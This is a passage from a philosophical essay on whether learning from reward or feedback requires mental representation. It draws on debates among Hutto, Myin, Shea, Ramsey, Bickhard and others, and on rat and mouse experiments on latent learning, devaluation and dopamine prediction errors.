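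Myin replied that hearing the adult changes the bird's brain and that these changes affect its later practice. Myin argued that the changes need not be described as storing information, because it is enough that they correspond to the song. Thomson answered that such a correspondence is information, but that representation requires more, including a role in controlling behaviour.

Birdsong is more awkward for the feedback account than lever pressing is. The rat's food comes from outside, but the bird's attempts succeed to the extent that they match a template, which the bird acquired by listening rather than from feedback. The template also seems able to be wrong. If the fledgling had heard the adult only through a bad loudspeaker, it might eventually match its template perfectly and still sing the wrong song. Shea could say that the template misrepresents the adult's song, assuming such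 templates evolved for copying adults. Hutto and Myin could say that listening has set the bird up badly for later life. It is hard to think of an experiment on the bird that would decide between these descriptions.

This makes the dispute look partly verbal. A blog post, *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, asks whether Hutto and Myin would object if we called these states "schmepresentations". *Behaviourism Redux* makes the opposite complaint, that people have tried contentless directedness before and it doesn't work. The comparison with behaviourism is only partly fair, because Hutto and Myin use learning histories as Skinner did but also rely on correspondences between inner states and the environment, which Skinner left out of his explanations. A feedback theorist who follows them gives up talk of truth and falsehood in animals but keeps much of what neuroscientists want from representations.

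### Doing a representation's job

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey asks whether a state that correlates with something, and that learning has put to use, also does the job of a representation. Ramsey thinks that many of the states scientists call representations don't, and are only links in a causal chain. The firing pin of a gun moves when someone pulls the trigger, and it is in the gun because it does so. But nobody would say that it informs the cartridge about the trigger, because it only passes on a push.

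The same criticism applies to Dretske's bird. Its inner state is connected to pecking because the state correlates with red pellets, but if all the state does is trigger a peck, it works much like the firing pin. By this standard, whether learning produces representations depends on what the learning builds. A map easily counts as a representation, because the user consults it in place of the ground and can get lost if it is wrong. A model-based learner's table of which action leads to which state has a good claim to count too, since the learner works out its moves from the table before making any of them. The node for the right arrow in the basic invasion-game defender probably doesn't count, because it just receives excitation from the arrow and passes it on to a move.

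Shea's machine is somewhere in between. It subtracts *r* from *t*, which makes sense as a way of finding the distance left to travel, so it does more than simply react to *r*. But one could build the same machine with a spring that pulls it towards 10, and the spring's length would vary with the distance just as well.

Egan doubts that content explains anything even in states that pass Ramsey's test. Shea argues that because the machine can get to 10 from many positions and by many different movements, an account that traced only the local causes of each movement would miss what these episodes have in common, which lies in the world outside the machine. Egan agrees that this pattern is real and that a good explanation must mention it. But she thinks we can do that by saying that *r* correlates with position and that the machine's internal processing takes it to the power source. In her view,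 adding that *r* *represents* position is a convenient way to draw attention to the correlation. She also argues that when several correlations would fit, Shea chooses the one that makes the neatest explanation, and that what counts as neatest is a fact about theorists.

Shea responds that Egan has granted everything the theory needs, and that they disagree only about the word "representation". Egan denies this, because if the correlations explain the machine's success, its contents don't. In the case of the machine, Egan's argument is stronger. Once we know that *r* usually matches position, that past recharging depended on the match, and that a fault has added 3 to *r*, we know why the machine stopped at 7, and calling *r* false just summarises these facts.

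This isn't a special problem for learned states, though. If content is a gloss, it is a gloss on the bees' dance too.

### Reading reinforcement learning

Neuroscientists took up reinforcement learning in the 1990s to model the brain, and they gave it a thoroughly representational reading. Rusanen and colleagues find this ironic, because reinforcement learning descends from Thorndike's law of effect and so might be expected to have less to do with representation than any other part of AI. They think the neuroscientists were right, though. Their argument responds to Myin and Hutto, who gave chasing and grasping a swirling leaf as an example of something we do without representation. Rusanen and colleagues allow that this may be true of a fly, which has little inertia and few choices. But a person has to combine sight with touch, coordinate eyes, arms and posture, and sometimes try a new movement,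 which past success can't fully explain.

Rusanen and colleagues identify two kinds of representation in reinforcement learning. A value estimate stands for the total reward the system can expect. A forward model stands for the states that would follow if the system took a certain action. Neither has to be a picture of what is in front of the system. Rusanen and colleagues think enactivists wrongly assume that all representations are such pictures. They describe a learning system whose designers did not require its hidden states to match the true state of the environment. The hidden states could take any form that helped the system predict and collect reward.

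This raises a difficulty, because a representation is supposed to be something that can be right or wrong, and if only reward matters, it is unclear what the system could be wrong about. Value estimates can be wrong about how much reward will follow, even when the system acts well. In the earlier example, a system could take 3 units at once or make a detour whose discounted reward was 9. If it had somehow arrived at estimates of 30 and 90, it would make the correct choice every time, yet both estimates would be ten times too high. The choice required little accuracy, since any two numbers would have led to it as long as the one for the detour was larger.

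The argument doesn't extend to everything that learns from reward. In Michie's matchbox machine, a win adds three beads of the colour played and a draw adds one. A move that has led to ten wins has gained as many beads as one that has led to thirty draws, though the first has a much better record. The number of beads determines how likely the machine is to play a move, but it is not a good estimate of how well the move will turn out, and the machine has no forward model either. Rusanen and colleagues accept that feedback may play only a causal role in some robots, adjusting the controls without representing anything. They also hold that a reward, even a disappointingly small one, can't be correct or incorrect, because it isn't about anything.

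Their case is therefore strongest for systems that predict. It shows that many reinforcement learners are easy to describe as having representations, and that this description refers to something in them that can be accurate or inaccurate. It doesn't show that a system must have representations to learn from success.

### The argument from mistakes

Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, try to show that fallible agents must have representations, without relying on any particular theory of where content comes from. Their first argument concerns an agent that is instrumentally rational, which means that it can choose suitable means to its goals. It need not deliberate or be conscious of choosing. The argument runs as follows:

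1. The agent is instrumentally rational.
2. If the agent is instrumentally rational and represents its situation well enough, it chooses means that are likely to achieve its goal.
3. But sometimes it chooses means that are not likely to achieve its goal.
4. So, in those cases, either it isn't instrumentally rational or it doesn't represent its situation well enough.
5. Since it is instrumentally rational, it doesn't represent its situation well enough.

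Bielecka and Miłkowski's main example is Alice, a student waiting for the direct bus to her university. The stop has no timetable, but she remembers that the bus usually comes at 9:05. She doesn't know that the company cancelled the service the day before. Sitting on the bench won't get her to the university, but she isn't being irrational. They think the best explanation is that she falsely believes a bus will come. They say this kind of mistake doesn't require language, because a dog makes it too when it searches the garden for a bone it left there, not knowing that its owner has taken it.

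The argument is valid, but it shows only that the agent doesn't represent its situation well enough, which is also true of a system that represents nothing at all. To get from step 5 to a false representation, we need to assume that a rational agent represents its situation in some way, and the feedback theorist denies this. Bielecka and Miłkowski seem to rely here on challenging their opponents to explain how Alice can be rational if she has no false belief.

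A feedback theorist can try to meet the challenge by appealing to the past. A bus has come many times when Alice waited at that pole at 9:05, so she waits again. She isn't irrational, because her way of acting has a good record and nothing has yet happened to change it. This explains her waiting quite well. But suppose a passer-by tells her about the cancellation. She gets up at once, before any wait has failed, and perhaps looks up another route or calls a friend with a car. A false belief that the passer-by corrected explains both why she waited and what she did next, while her history of successful waiting explains only why she waited.

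The dog is a harder case than it first seems, because it may have buried the bone in that spot only once and never dug there before. If so, no past success at that spot explains the digging. The feedback theorist has to say that digging where it has buried something has generally worked elsewhere. Then something in the dog must connect this spot with the earlier burying. This could be a memory with content, or only a trace that makes the spot attractive. We can't tell which just from the fact that the dog digs and finds nothing.

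### From failure to falsehood

Bielecka and Miłkowski anticipate the reply that we merely treat Alice and the dog *as if* they had beliefs, so they offer a second argument, about mechanisms inside the agent. In some experiments, people learn to hold back a response when a masked signal appears, even though they don't notice the signal. If Bob, one of these subjects, does badly, we can't blame him, because he didn't know what success depended on. The explanation must lie in the mechanisms that control his responses. If those mechanisms are working properly and represent the situation well enough, they will select suitable responses. Sometimes they are working properly but don't select suitable responses, so they must not be representing the situation well enough. If Bob later improves, it is because the mechanisms have corrected this error.

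This argument has the same gap as the first. A mechanism can work properly, represent nothing, and still produce an unsuitable response because circumstances have changed. To close the gap, Bielecka and Miłkowski claim that we explain a learner's growing success by the growing accuracy of its representations. If all learning from mistakes were like this, the feedback account would need representation.

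But the invasion-game defender learns after a reversal without correcting anything that we have to call false. The trained defender described earlier has weights of 9 for right and 1 for left, and a forgetting rate of a fiftieth. After 34 failed moves to the right in a row, forgetting alone has reduced the weight for right from 9 to about 5, and the probability of going right has dropped from 90% to 83%. The rest of the change comes from rewards for successful moves to the left. The defender never compares what it got with what it expected. The rewards and the forgetting rule account for the whole change, so we can, but need not, describe the weight of 9 as a belief that the right arrow means right and the change as a correction of that belief.

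A shortage of reward can therefore improve behaviour without any state having been false. Evolution provides another example. When doctors use an antibiotic, the susceptible bacteria die and the resistant ones multiply. The population does better after many failures, but we don't conclude that it used to misrepresent the antibiotic.

Bielecka and Miłkowski concede much of this. They accept that some simple behaviour, like a bacterium's swimming towards food, succeeds or fails without representation, and that some control systems adapt by negative feedback without being sensitive to the contents of anything. Their example of a device without representation is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. They even say that machine learning, which constantly computes a difference between expected and actual values, need not produce genuine representations. They cite a theorem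 that every optimal controller contains a model of what it controls, but add that having a model in this sense is not enough for representation.

Bielecka and Miłkowski think the deciding factor is whether the system keeps track of its own accuracy. Suppose a controller is supposed to keep an engine at 100 revolutions a minute, but a slipping belt makes its sensor show only four fifths of the true speed. The controller speeds the engine up until the sensor shows 100, when the true speed is 125. It then detects no discrepancy. A better controller has a second, independent sensor, which shows 125, so it can detect that the two sensors disagree and adjust for it. Bielecka and Miłkowski think only something like the second controller is sensitive to whether its states are accurate, and not merely to the states themselves.

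This is a reasonable place to draw a line, though a sceptic like Myin would say that a disagreement between two sensors is just another discrepancy. Wherever the line falls, much learning from success is on the side without representation. The rat, for example, gets food but no second reading to check it against. So the argument from mistakes, as its defenders qualify it, applies to systems that monitor their accuracy, not to everything that learns from the results of its actions.

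### Errors that the system can detect

Bickhard (2009), in *The interactivist model*, sets a stricter requirement than most theorists of content. The organism itself, and not just an observer, must be able to detect its errors, at least occasionally. Otherwise, Bickhard argues, error could not guide its behaviour and it could not learn. Jerry Fodor made a related observation about frogs, which snap at pellets as well as flies. Frogs apparently can't find out that they were mistaken and recover, as people can.

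Bickhard believes teleosemantics fails this requirement. On Millikan's and Dretske's theories, a state's content depends on the past, and the organism has no access to its past as such. A chance duplicate of a lion, like swampman, would behave just as the original does, though on these theories its states would have no contents. So contents, as these theories describe them, make no difference to what a lion does. Bickhard objects in particular to Dretske's claim that a state comes to cause a movement *because* of what the state correlates with. The bird can't detect the correlation, so Bickhard doesn't see how the correlation could affect it.

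This last objection overlooks success feedback. The bird doesn't have to detect the correlation, because the correlation affects it through the food that pecking brings. But Bickhard is right that this explains only how the state got its role, and that it doesn't let the bird tell, on a particular occasion, that the state is false.

There is also an old sceptical puzzle about how you could detect your own errors, since checking a representation against the world would apparently require stepping outside yourself to compare the two. Bickhard answers that the comparison can take place inside the organism. When an organism starts to do something, it is prepared for the interaction to go in certain ways. A frog with a fly on one side and a worm on the other can eat either, and being ready to eat one involves anticipating how that would go. If the interaction then goes differently, the anticipation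 is false, and it is false for the frog. Both the preparation and the actual course of events are processes in the frog, so it can register the mismatch without knowing anything else about flies.

Bickhard's theory is in some ways close to the feedback account. It holds that representation emerges from activity that can succeed or fail, so an organism doesn't need representation before it can act. But the theory depends on anticipation, and the law of effect doesn't. If food only stamps in a connection, as Thorndike thought, then nothing is contradicted when a rat presses the lever and gets no food. The connection just isn't strengthened. Bickhard also says that an action "presupposes" the conditions under which it works, and that this is already a minimal kind of content. That seems too weak a standard for content. A key works only in the right lock, but nothing in the key is false when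 someone turns it in the wrong one. The frog differs from the key only if it is ready for one course of events and registers a different one.

The errors a system detects in itself need not be errors of representation. Holroyd (2005) discusses a model of how people notice slips in tasks that demand fast responses. The model learns by reinforcement which combinations of stimulus and response have led to bad outcomes. When one of those combinations occurs again, the model can register an error before any outcome arrives. It can detect a bad response in this way without detecting a false belief about the stimulus. In a slip of this kind, the person typically saw the stimulus correctly but pressed the wrong key.

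### Prediction errors

Many learning rules compare an expectation with a result. In the Q-learning rule described earlier, researchers call the difference a prediction error. Despite what the name suggests, this difference can be nonzero when the system's picture of the world is accurate, and zero when the picture is mistaken.

Suppose an action always ends the episode, and gives a reward of 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. The correct estimate of its average reward is 5. A system that already has this estimate still gets a prediction error every time it acts, +5 when it is rewarded and −5 when it isn't. If the learning rate is 0.5, the next estimate will be 7.5 or 2.5, so the update replaces an accurate estimate with an inaccurate one.

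A prediction error can also be zero when the estimate is badly wrong. In the detour example, the system's first move to state 2 produced no prediction error, so its estimate for that move stayed at 0, although the true value was 9.

A prediction error is a difference between two quantities available to the system, while an error of representation is a difference between what a state stands for and how things are. The two tend to go together over many trials, which is why the learning rule works. But a learner can use prediction errors even if there is no fact about whether its states misrepresent anything, just as a governor can use a difference in speed.

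A sceptic about content could object that the two examples assume what they are meant to show, since calling 5 the right estimate and 0 the wrong one already treats these numbers as claims about reward. The sceptic would instead say that 5 is the value the number would hover around if the system learned slowly for long enough. Both descriptions fit the same arithmetic, and the learning rule gives no reason to prefer either. Whether the number is an estimate that could be false depends on what else the system does with it, for instance whether the system can combine it with new information to choose an action that no reward has yet strengthened.

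## Animals that learn without reward or act on changed values

The feedback account has most difficulty explaining animals that learn without reward or punishment, and animals that change their behavior before the new behavior has had any result. Psychologists have found both in rats.

### Learning a maze for nothing

Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published the classic experiment on learning without reward in 1930. They ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze: one group always found food at the end, another never did, and the third found none until day 11 (Tufts University, *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction*). Each rat had one run a day, and by day 12 the late-fed rats were doing as well as the rats that had always found food (Macmillan, *Latent learning of a maze*). The late-fed rats went on to do even better (Ormrod, 2008).

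If food works by stamping in the turns that led to it, the late-fed rats should have started learning on day 11. On day 12 they should have been about as good as the always-fed rats were on day 2. A Q-learner like the one in the earlier example would have learned nothing in the first ten days, because without rewards all its estimates would have stayed at 0. The first food would have raised its estimate for the last turn only, and the improvement would have spread back through the maze by one turn a day. The fading "glow" in Räz's maze example would work faster, since one reward strengthens all the recent moves. But it would have worked just as fast for the always-fed rats from day 1, and they improved much more gradually.

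Tolman and Honzik concluded that the late-fed rats had learned the maze's layout during the ten days without a food reward, but used this knowledge only once they had a reason to. Psychologists call this latent learning.

A feedback theorist might reply that exploring is itself rewarding, and some evidence supports this. Ormrod notes that the rats improved somewhat even when they got no food, so presumably something about the maze, or about getting out of it, rewarded them. Rats also seem to like having something to look at. *Visual stimulus complexity and food vs. food alone as rewards for rats* (May, Beauchamp and Pollock, 2014) reports two experiments in which rats made more correct choices when those choices brought a complex visual stimulus as well as food.

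But a reward for exploring would strengthen whatever the rats did while they explored, including turning into dead ends. It would also have been present from the first day, so it doesn't explain the sudden change after day 11. At most it explains why the rats learned about the maze, not how they used what they had learned to get quickly to a place that had only just become worth reaching.

A better reply is that the feedback account concerns only what gives behaviour its goals, and the late-fed rats did not hurry to the end of the maze until they had found food there. Butlin's theory is consistent with this result because it allows for model-based learning. The experiment counts against Thorndike's broader claim about all learning, and against the view that the rat has no inner record of where the turns lead.

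It is less clear that the record is a map. A list of which turn comes after which would have served the rats in the 1930 experiment just as well. In a 1948 article, Tolman wrote that "something like a field map of the environment gets established in the rat's brain", and most commentators therefore think he was an early believer in mental representations. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that Tolman remained a behaviourist and that the map was a metaphor, or sometimes an actual diagram, for the causes of behaviour that psychologists study. Tolman hardly mentioned the maps again in the remaining 12 years of his career, and he went on describing his theoretical terms as aids to thinking. I find it hard to read a phrase about the rat's brain as referring only to a diagram. Still, Delmore is right that Tolman said little about what the maps were like. In 1954,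 the critics Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl admitted that the experiments embarrassed stimulus-response theorists but found Tolman's own theory obscure.

### Linking two sounds

One can always suspect a hidden reward in a maze. Sensory preconditioning gives the experimenter more control. The experimenter first presents two stimuli together, when neither matters to the animal, and only later makes one of them matter.

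Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, trained fourteen male rats with four sounds. First the rats heard sound A followed by sound B, and sound C followed by sound D, without any reward. Then, over six sessions, food pellets followed B but not D, and the rats learned to go to the food port when they heard B. Finally, the researchers played all four sounds and measured how long the rats spent at the port. Although neither A nor C had ever come just before food, all six rats in the control group spent longer at the port during A than during C. This difference could only have come from the first stage, when B followed A and neither sound had been paired with food.

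This might work in two ways. Hearing B with food might have reminded the rats of A, so that A gained some value of its own during the second stage. Or the rats might have put the two links together when they heard A in the test. Results from the other eight rats help decide between these. The researchers silenced part of these rats' orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, during the test only. The rats still responded more to B than to D, but they didn't reliably respond more to A than to C. If A had already had its own value, they would probably have responded to it much as they did to B. Costa and colleagues also cite earlier work in which rats responded less to A after the food it indirectly predicted had lost its value.

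The difference between the groups is not very secure because there were so few rats. A one-sided test comparing how many rats in each group clearly favoured A gave a p-value of 0.043, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. But the result agrees with earlier experiments that silenced the same region by other methods.

### Food that has gone bad

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained rats with a food reward and then changed its value. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one type of food and got another type free. The two foods were sugar pellets and grain pellets, according to Perez and Dickinson (2019) in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one type, until they refused to eat it. For the experimental group this was the food they had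 pressed for, and for the control group it was the free food. When the experimenters returned the lever, the experimental group pressed it less than the control group did.

The lever produced no food during this test. If it had, the rats could have learned from the taste that pressing now brought disgusting food, and success feedback would explain the result. Getting no food is also feedback, and it eventually makes any rat press less, but it can't explain the difference between the groups because neither got any.

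The free pellets also address the possibility that a rat presses less because it dislikes the whole chamber, having eaten a food there that it now can't stand. In the second of their two experiments, Adams and Dickinson strictly alternated the free and earned foods within each session, so the chamber was no more closely associated with one than with the other. The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for still pressed less than the control group. Later tests confirmed that the control group's aversion was about as strong.

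The Q-learner in the earlier example would fail this test. If somebody spoiled the 10-unit reward while it was away from the task, its estimate for the detour would still be 9, and it would take the detour again. A system with a model would multiply 0.9 by 0 instead of 10, and immediately take the 3 units.

A system could also pass the test without a full model. Suppose it stores how much of each outcome to expect from each action, discounted for delay, and keeps a separate record of what each outcome is worth. Its entry for the detour would be 0.9 of the big reward, so the detour would be worth 9 when the reward is worth 10, and 0 as soon as the reward is worth nothing. Researchers call this kind of store a successor representation, and Costa and colleagues suggest that something like it might help explain their results. So to pass the test, a rat needs information about which outcome follows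 pressing, but it doesn't have to work through the steps in between.

### Belief and desire

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued in 1990 that we should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if the action depends both on whether it causes the outcome (the belief criterion) and on what the outcome is worth to the animal now (the desire criterion). Their *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995) defends this proposal against critics. According to *Actions and Habits* (2018), when changing the value of an outcome changes the behaviour, the change must come about because the action produced that particular outcome. The free pellets allowed Adams and Dickinson to check this.

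Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails to achieve its apparent goal. A pigeon will peck at a small visual stimulus that regularly comes before food. Heyes and Dickinson describe an experimenter who began to withhold the food whenever a pigeon pecked. At first the pigeon pecked on every trial and got no food, so the stimulus stopped being a sign of food and the pecking died away. Once the pigeon had stopped pecking, the food came back, the stimulus became a sign of food again, and the pecking returned. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

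Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff suggested that an animal in this position might still believe that its approach brings food, since it sometimes gets food. Heyes and Dickinson answered that the timing doesn't fit this explanation, because the pigeon gets its food on the trials when it holds back, and those trials start it pecking again.

The pigeon is also a problem for the feedback account. Holding back brought food and pecking didn't, so by the law of effect the pigeon should have learned to hold back. Its pecking apparently depends on what the stimulus predicts and hardly at all on what pecking achieves. The rats that went to the food port when they heard A may have been doing something similar, because the food in that experiment came whatever they did. So sensory preconditioning shows that rats can learn without success, but not that they use this learning in goal-directed action. Heyes and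 Dickinson say much the same about cognitive maps. A map might affect what an animal does without the animal using it as a map, and they think the only way to find out is to study actions whose results the experimenter can change.

### Is devaluation feedback?

One could also object that the rats in the devaluation experiment did get new feedback, since eating the pellets made them ill, a clear failure.

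Some evidence supports this. Dickinson and G. R. Dawson found in the late 1980s that a shift from hunger to thirst changed how hard rats worked for sugar solution only if they had already had a chance to consume both the solution and food pellets while thirsty. A rat apparently can't tell from its thirst alone that sugar solution is worth having. So rats learn even the present value of an outcome from experience, by eating or drinking it in the relevant state.

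But the rats learn only about the food this way, not about the lever, which wasn't there when they became ill. For their dislike of the pellets to make them press less, they need something that connects pressing with those pellets and not with the free ones. They acquired this connection by pressing and getting pellets, so in one sense it did come from feedback. However, Thorndike's theory can't account for it, since the bond that food stamps in need not retain any information about what the food was.

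A defender of the feedback account could accept the connection but deny that it represents anything. On this view, pressing has become linked to pellets and pellets to nausea, so when the rat starts to press, activity spreads along the chain and stops the rat. By contrast, on Dickinson's 2016 definition, quoted in *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, an animal whose action is goal-directed represents both how the action causes its outcome and what that outcome is worth now.

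Devaluation alone doesn't show whether the animal has a simple link between pressing and pellets or a belief that pressing causes pellets, because either would have the same effect in this test. But even a simple link does more than the firing pin in Ramsey's comparison, because it can favour or discourage pressing depending on what has since happened to the pellets. This meets at least part of the condition that the learner be able to combine what it has stored with new information. A feedback theorist who calls the link a mere trace is using "trace" to cover much of what other people mean by "representation".

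### When the effect disappears

The first attempts to show an effect of devaluation all failed. Perez and Dickinson cite three, from 1974, 1975 and 1980, and attribute the failures to the schedule on which the rats had earned their food. Those experiments used an interval schedule, where food becomes available after some time has passed and the next press collects it. Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule, where every press has the same chance of producing food.

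Dickinson and colleagues compared the two schedules in 1983. They matched pairs of rats so that a press was equally likely to produce food on either schedule, and devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats on the ratio schedule. They got the same result when they instead matched how often food came. Other laboratories have replicated the difference many times.

This is a problem for any theory on which the probability of reward determines how an action is controlled. Perez and Dickinson think the important thing is whether pressing more brings more. Suppose a rat on a ratio schedule gets one pellet for every ten presses. If it goes from 10 to 20 presses a minute, it goes from 1 pellet a minute to 2. For an interval schedule, one widely used formula for the rate of reward is

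Y = B / (tB + a)

where B is the rate of pressing, t is the average interval and a depends on the conditions of the experiment. If t is one minute and a is 1, then 10 presses a minute earn 0.91 pellets and 20 presses earn 0.95. The extra work brings almost nothing. In the theory, the rat keeps a short running memory of how much it pressed and how much food it got in recent stretches of time. The more closely the two have varied together, the more strongly it learns that pressing produces the food.

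People seem to respond to the same thing. In a 2001 study by Phil Reed, volunteers pressed a space bar in an imaginary investment task. They judged pressing it to be more effective on a ratio schedule than on an interval schedule, even when rewards were equally probable or equally frequent on both.

In 1982 Adams reported that rats kept pressing for devalued food if they had been trained extensively beforehand. Psychologists usually describe this as an action becoming a habit. Perez and Dickinson can explain it as another loss of correlation, because a well-practised rat presses at a steady, high rate and so rarely finds out what happens when it doesn't press. Their theory also fits an experiment in which Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson gave rats two levers, one for grain pellets and one for sugar solution, both on interval schedules. A rat that moves between two levers is always leaving one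 of them alone, and these rats remained sensitive to devaluation, even when only one lever was present in the test. Rats trained with a single lever did not reduce their pressing after devaluation.

Long practice doesn't always produce a habit, though. In a 2019 experiment, rats performed a sequence of different actions for food and were still sensitive to its value after 60 days of training. In other rats with long training on two tasks, devaluing the reward no longer affected lever pressing but still affected chain pulling. Thrailkill, Michaud and Bouton (2021), in *Reinforcer Predictability and Stimulus Salience Promote Discriminated Habit Learning*, say that researchers know little about what encourages habits to form. The two factors in their title are how predictable the reward is and how noticeable the stimulus is.

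A more general difficulty with inferring habit when devaluation makes no difference is that the procedure may not have worked. An experimenter who made rats thirsty and saw no change in how they worked for sugar solution might conclude that they were pressing from habit, when they had never learned what sugar solution is like when one is thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson use this example to warn against reading too much into a negative result, which is weaker evidence than sensitivity to devaluation.

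The experiments on schedules count against a simple version of the feedback account in a way that the original devaluation result doesn't. Two rats can have had the same chance of success when pressing, yet one stops when the food loses its value and the other continues. Past success shaped both rats, so it doesn't explain why they differ. The difference comes from how much each rat's history allowed it to learn about the effect of its pressing.

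### What dopamine teaches

Neuroscientists have looked for these two ways of controlling behaviour in the brain, often by measuring dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release when an animal learns. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* explains the standard theory, in which dopamine carries a reward prediction error like the one in the Q-learning rule. According to this theory, the error teaches the animal how much reward to expect after a cue but not what the reward is. A brain that learned only in this way would have the same trouble with devaluation as the Q-learner.

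Two studies from 2025 complicate this theory from opposite directions. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) found a dopamine signal that does not depend on reward. To earn a reward, their mice poked their noses into a port, heard a burst of tones, and went left or right depending on whether most of the tones were high or low. When the researchers destroyed the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, before training, the mice learned more slowly than other mice and never became as good at the task.

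Dopamine in this region rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site. Making the reward larger or smaller than usual did not significantly change the signal. The signal shrank as the mice learned which way they would turn after each sound, and it grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. Greenstreet and colleagues conclude that it is an action prediction error, the difference between the action a mouse takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action.

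They then used light to release dopamine there as the mice made their choices. Over a session, the mice became more likely to make the same choice after the same sound. The light didn't bias them toward that choice on the trials when it was on, so the mice were apparently learning from the dopamine, not just being moved by it. Releasing the dopamine when the outcome arrived had no effect. The mice also didn't come to like or avoid a place where the dopamine was released.

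A signal like this can't teach an animal the right answer by itself. Suppose a mouse goes left half the time when it hears low tones. Going left is then predicted with a strength of only 0.5, so each time the mouse does it, there is an error of 0.5 that strengthens the link between low tones and left. Going right produces the same error and strengthens the link to right, so neither side gains in the long run. In a computer model with only this kind of learning, Greenstreet and colleagues found that performance stayed at chance. A model that learned from reward prediction errors could do the task, and one with both kinds of learning mastered it faster. The reward system first made the correct choice more frequent, and repetition then strengthened the link between the tone and that choice.

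The mice seemed to learn in the same order. Switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum had no effect early in training, and had a consistent effect only once the mice chose correctly more than 65% of the time.

If this is right, some habits become strong through repetition, which is closer to Thorndike's law of exercise than to his law of effect. Past success then explains these habits only indirectly. The mouse repeats the turn because it has often made it before, and it did so because the turn used to bring a reward.

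The argument has some gaps. The models predict that associations learned by repetition will survive devaluation, but these experiments did not include a devaluation test. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the same region responds to threats such as puffs of air. Greenstreet and colleagues saw this in their own mice too, and suggest that two sets of neurons may be involved. They also propose that reward prediction errors drive goal-directed learning while action prediction errors drive habits. This seems premature, because the reward-based part of their model stores values, as the Q-learner does. If the reward went bad while the mouse was out of the apparatus, that part would carry on as before. To explain why a rat stops pressing, we need a third kind of learning, which keeps track of what leads to what.

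The sensory preconditioning experiment gives some idea of how the brain might do this. Costa and colleagues recorded dopamine in two other parts of the striatum while the rats heard the neutral sounds. All four sounds caused a burst of dopamine at first. The bursts got smaller with repetition, but they shrank faster for B and D, which the rats could predict, than for A and C, which came without warning. In a separate group of five rats, the researchers reversed the order after the rats had got used to it, and the response to B returned as soon as B came first. In another six rats they swapped the second sounds, so that D followed A and B followed C, and the response increased again. So the signal depended on which sound the rats had reason to expect, not merely on whether they expected one.

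A defender of the standard theory could say that this is still a reward prediction error, because novel sounds are valuable in that they might turn out to be useful. This is another form of the idea that exploration has its own reward. Costa and colleagues reply that rats will not work for sounds used in this kind of training. They also point out that the response to A declined as A came to predict another sound. If the sounds had been rewarding, it should have grown, as the response to B did later when B predicted food.

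These recordings alone don't prove that dopamine causes this learning, though earlier experiments that switched dopamine neurons on and off during a similar task suggest that it does. Unexpectedly, the control rats' dopamine responses to A and C were about the same in the final test, even though the rats behaved differently towards the two sounds.

### Representation for some behaviour only

A feedback theorist might now limit the account to habits. Perhaps rats that respond to devaluation represent the outcomes of their actions, while animals acting from habit don't.

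The same press can be partly goal-directed and partly habitual. Devaluation usually reduces pressing without ending it. According to *Actions and Habits*, the goal-directed and habit systems work in parallel and their effects add up, so habit accounts for the few presses a rat still makes for pellets it now finds disgusting. On this view, the feedback account partly explains many actions and perhaps fully explains a few.

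Accepting that an animal has some representations doesn't require accepting that it has many. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, holds that animals can have "islands of practical rationality", where they have reasons for acting in one context that they can't use in others. A rat may know that this lever brings these pellets but be unable to use that knowledge for anything else. Butterfill points out that even people often act purposefully without being aware of their reasons. Someone running for the last bus may not know whether they are trying to reach it before it leaves or hoping that the driver will see them and wait. The rat's knowledge of the lever could guide its pressing in the same unreflective way.

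By Heyes and Dickinson's criteria, however, habits are not goal-directed. If the feedback account holds only for habits, it no longer explains goal-directed behaviour in their sense, which it was meant to explain.

An overtrained rat that keeps pressing a lever for pellets it won't eat still has a goal in Butlin's weaker sense. It presses because pressing used to bring food, and getting food is still what its pressing is for. This explains why something seems to have gone wrong when the rat leaves the pellets in the tray. But the same is true of a rat that stopped pressing as soon as the pellets made it ill, so having a goal in this sense doesn't explain why one rat stopped and the other didn't.

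## Acting for absent and future goals

When a rat stops pressing a lever for spoiled pellets, the lever is in front of it. But people also act for the sake of things that aren't present, such as when they buy coffee beans for tomorrow's breakfast. In 1994 the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that such cases are the real difficulty for anyone who wants to explain action without representation. They accepted that some simple robots of the time moved around without representing anything, but those robots could always respond directly to something around them. Clark and Toribio called a problem "representation-hungry" if the agent has nothing around it that it can respond to directly.

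In *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, Facchin explains that representation-hungry problems concern either absent or abstract targets. An absent target, such as tomorrow's coffee or a fight that may never happen, sends the agent no signal. An abstract target does send signals, but they have nothing in common that would identify it. For example, the pope's ring, robes and staff look nothing alike, and nothing in their appearance marks them as the pope's.

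Clark and Toribio's main animal example is about macaques. A macaque that grooms a high-ranking female tends to get her support in fights. Other macaques that have seen the grooming avoid fighting that animal, and they go on avoiding it long after the grooming has stopped. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents sometimes coordinate their behaviour with something absent, merely possible or abstract.
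2. Such a thing can't guide the behaviour through its present effects on the agent.
3. So something else that is available to the agent now must guide it.
4. The agent's surroundings don't supply this.
5. So something inside the agent must stand in for the missing thing.

The cat at the empty mousehole raised the same difficulty for cybernetics. Clark and Toribio claimed only that nobody had explained these cases without representation, not that doing so was impossible.

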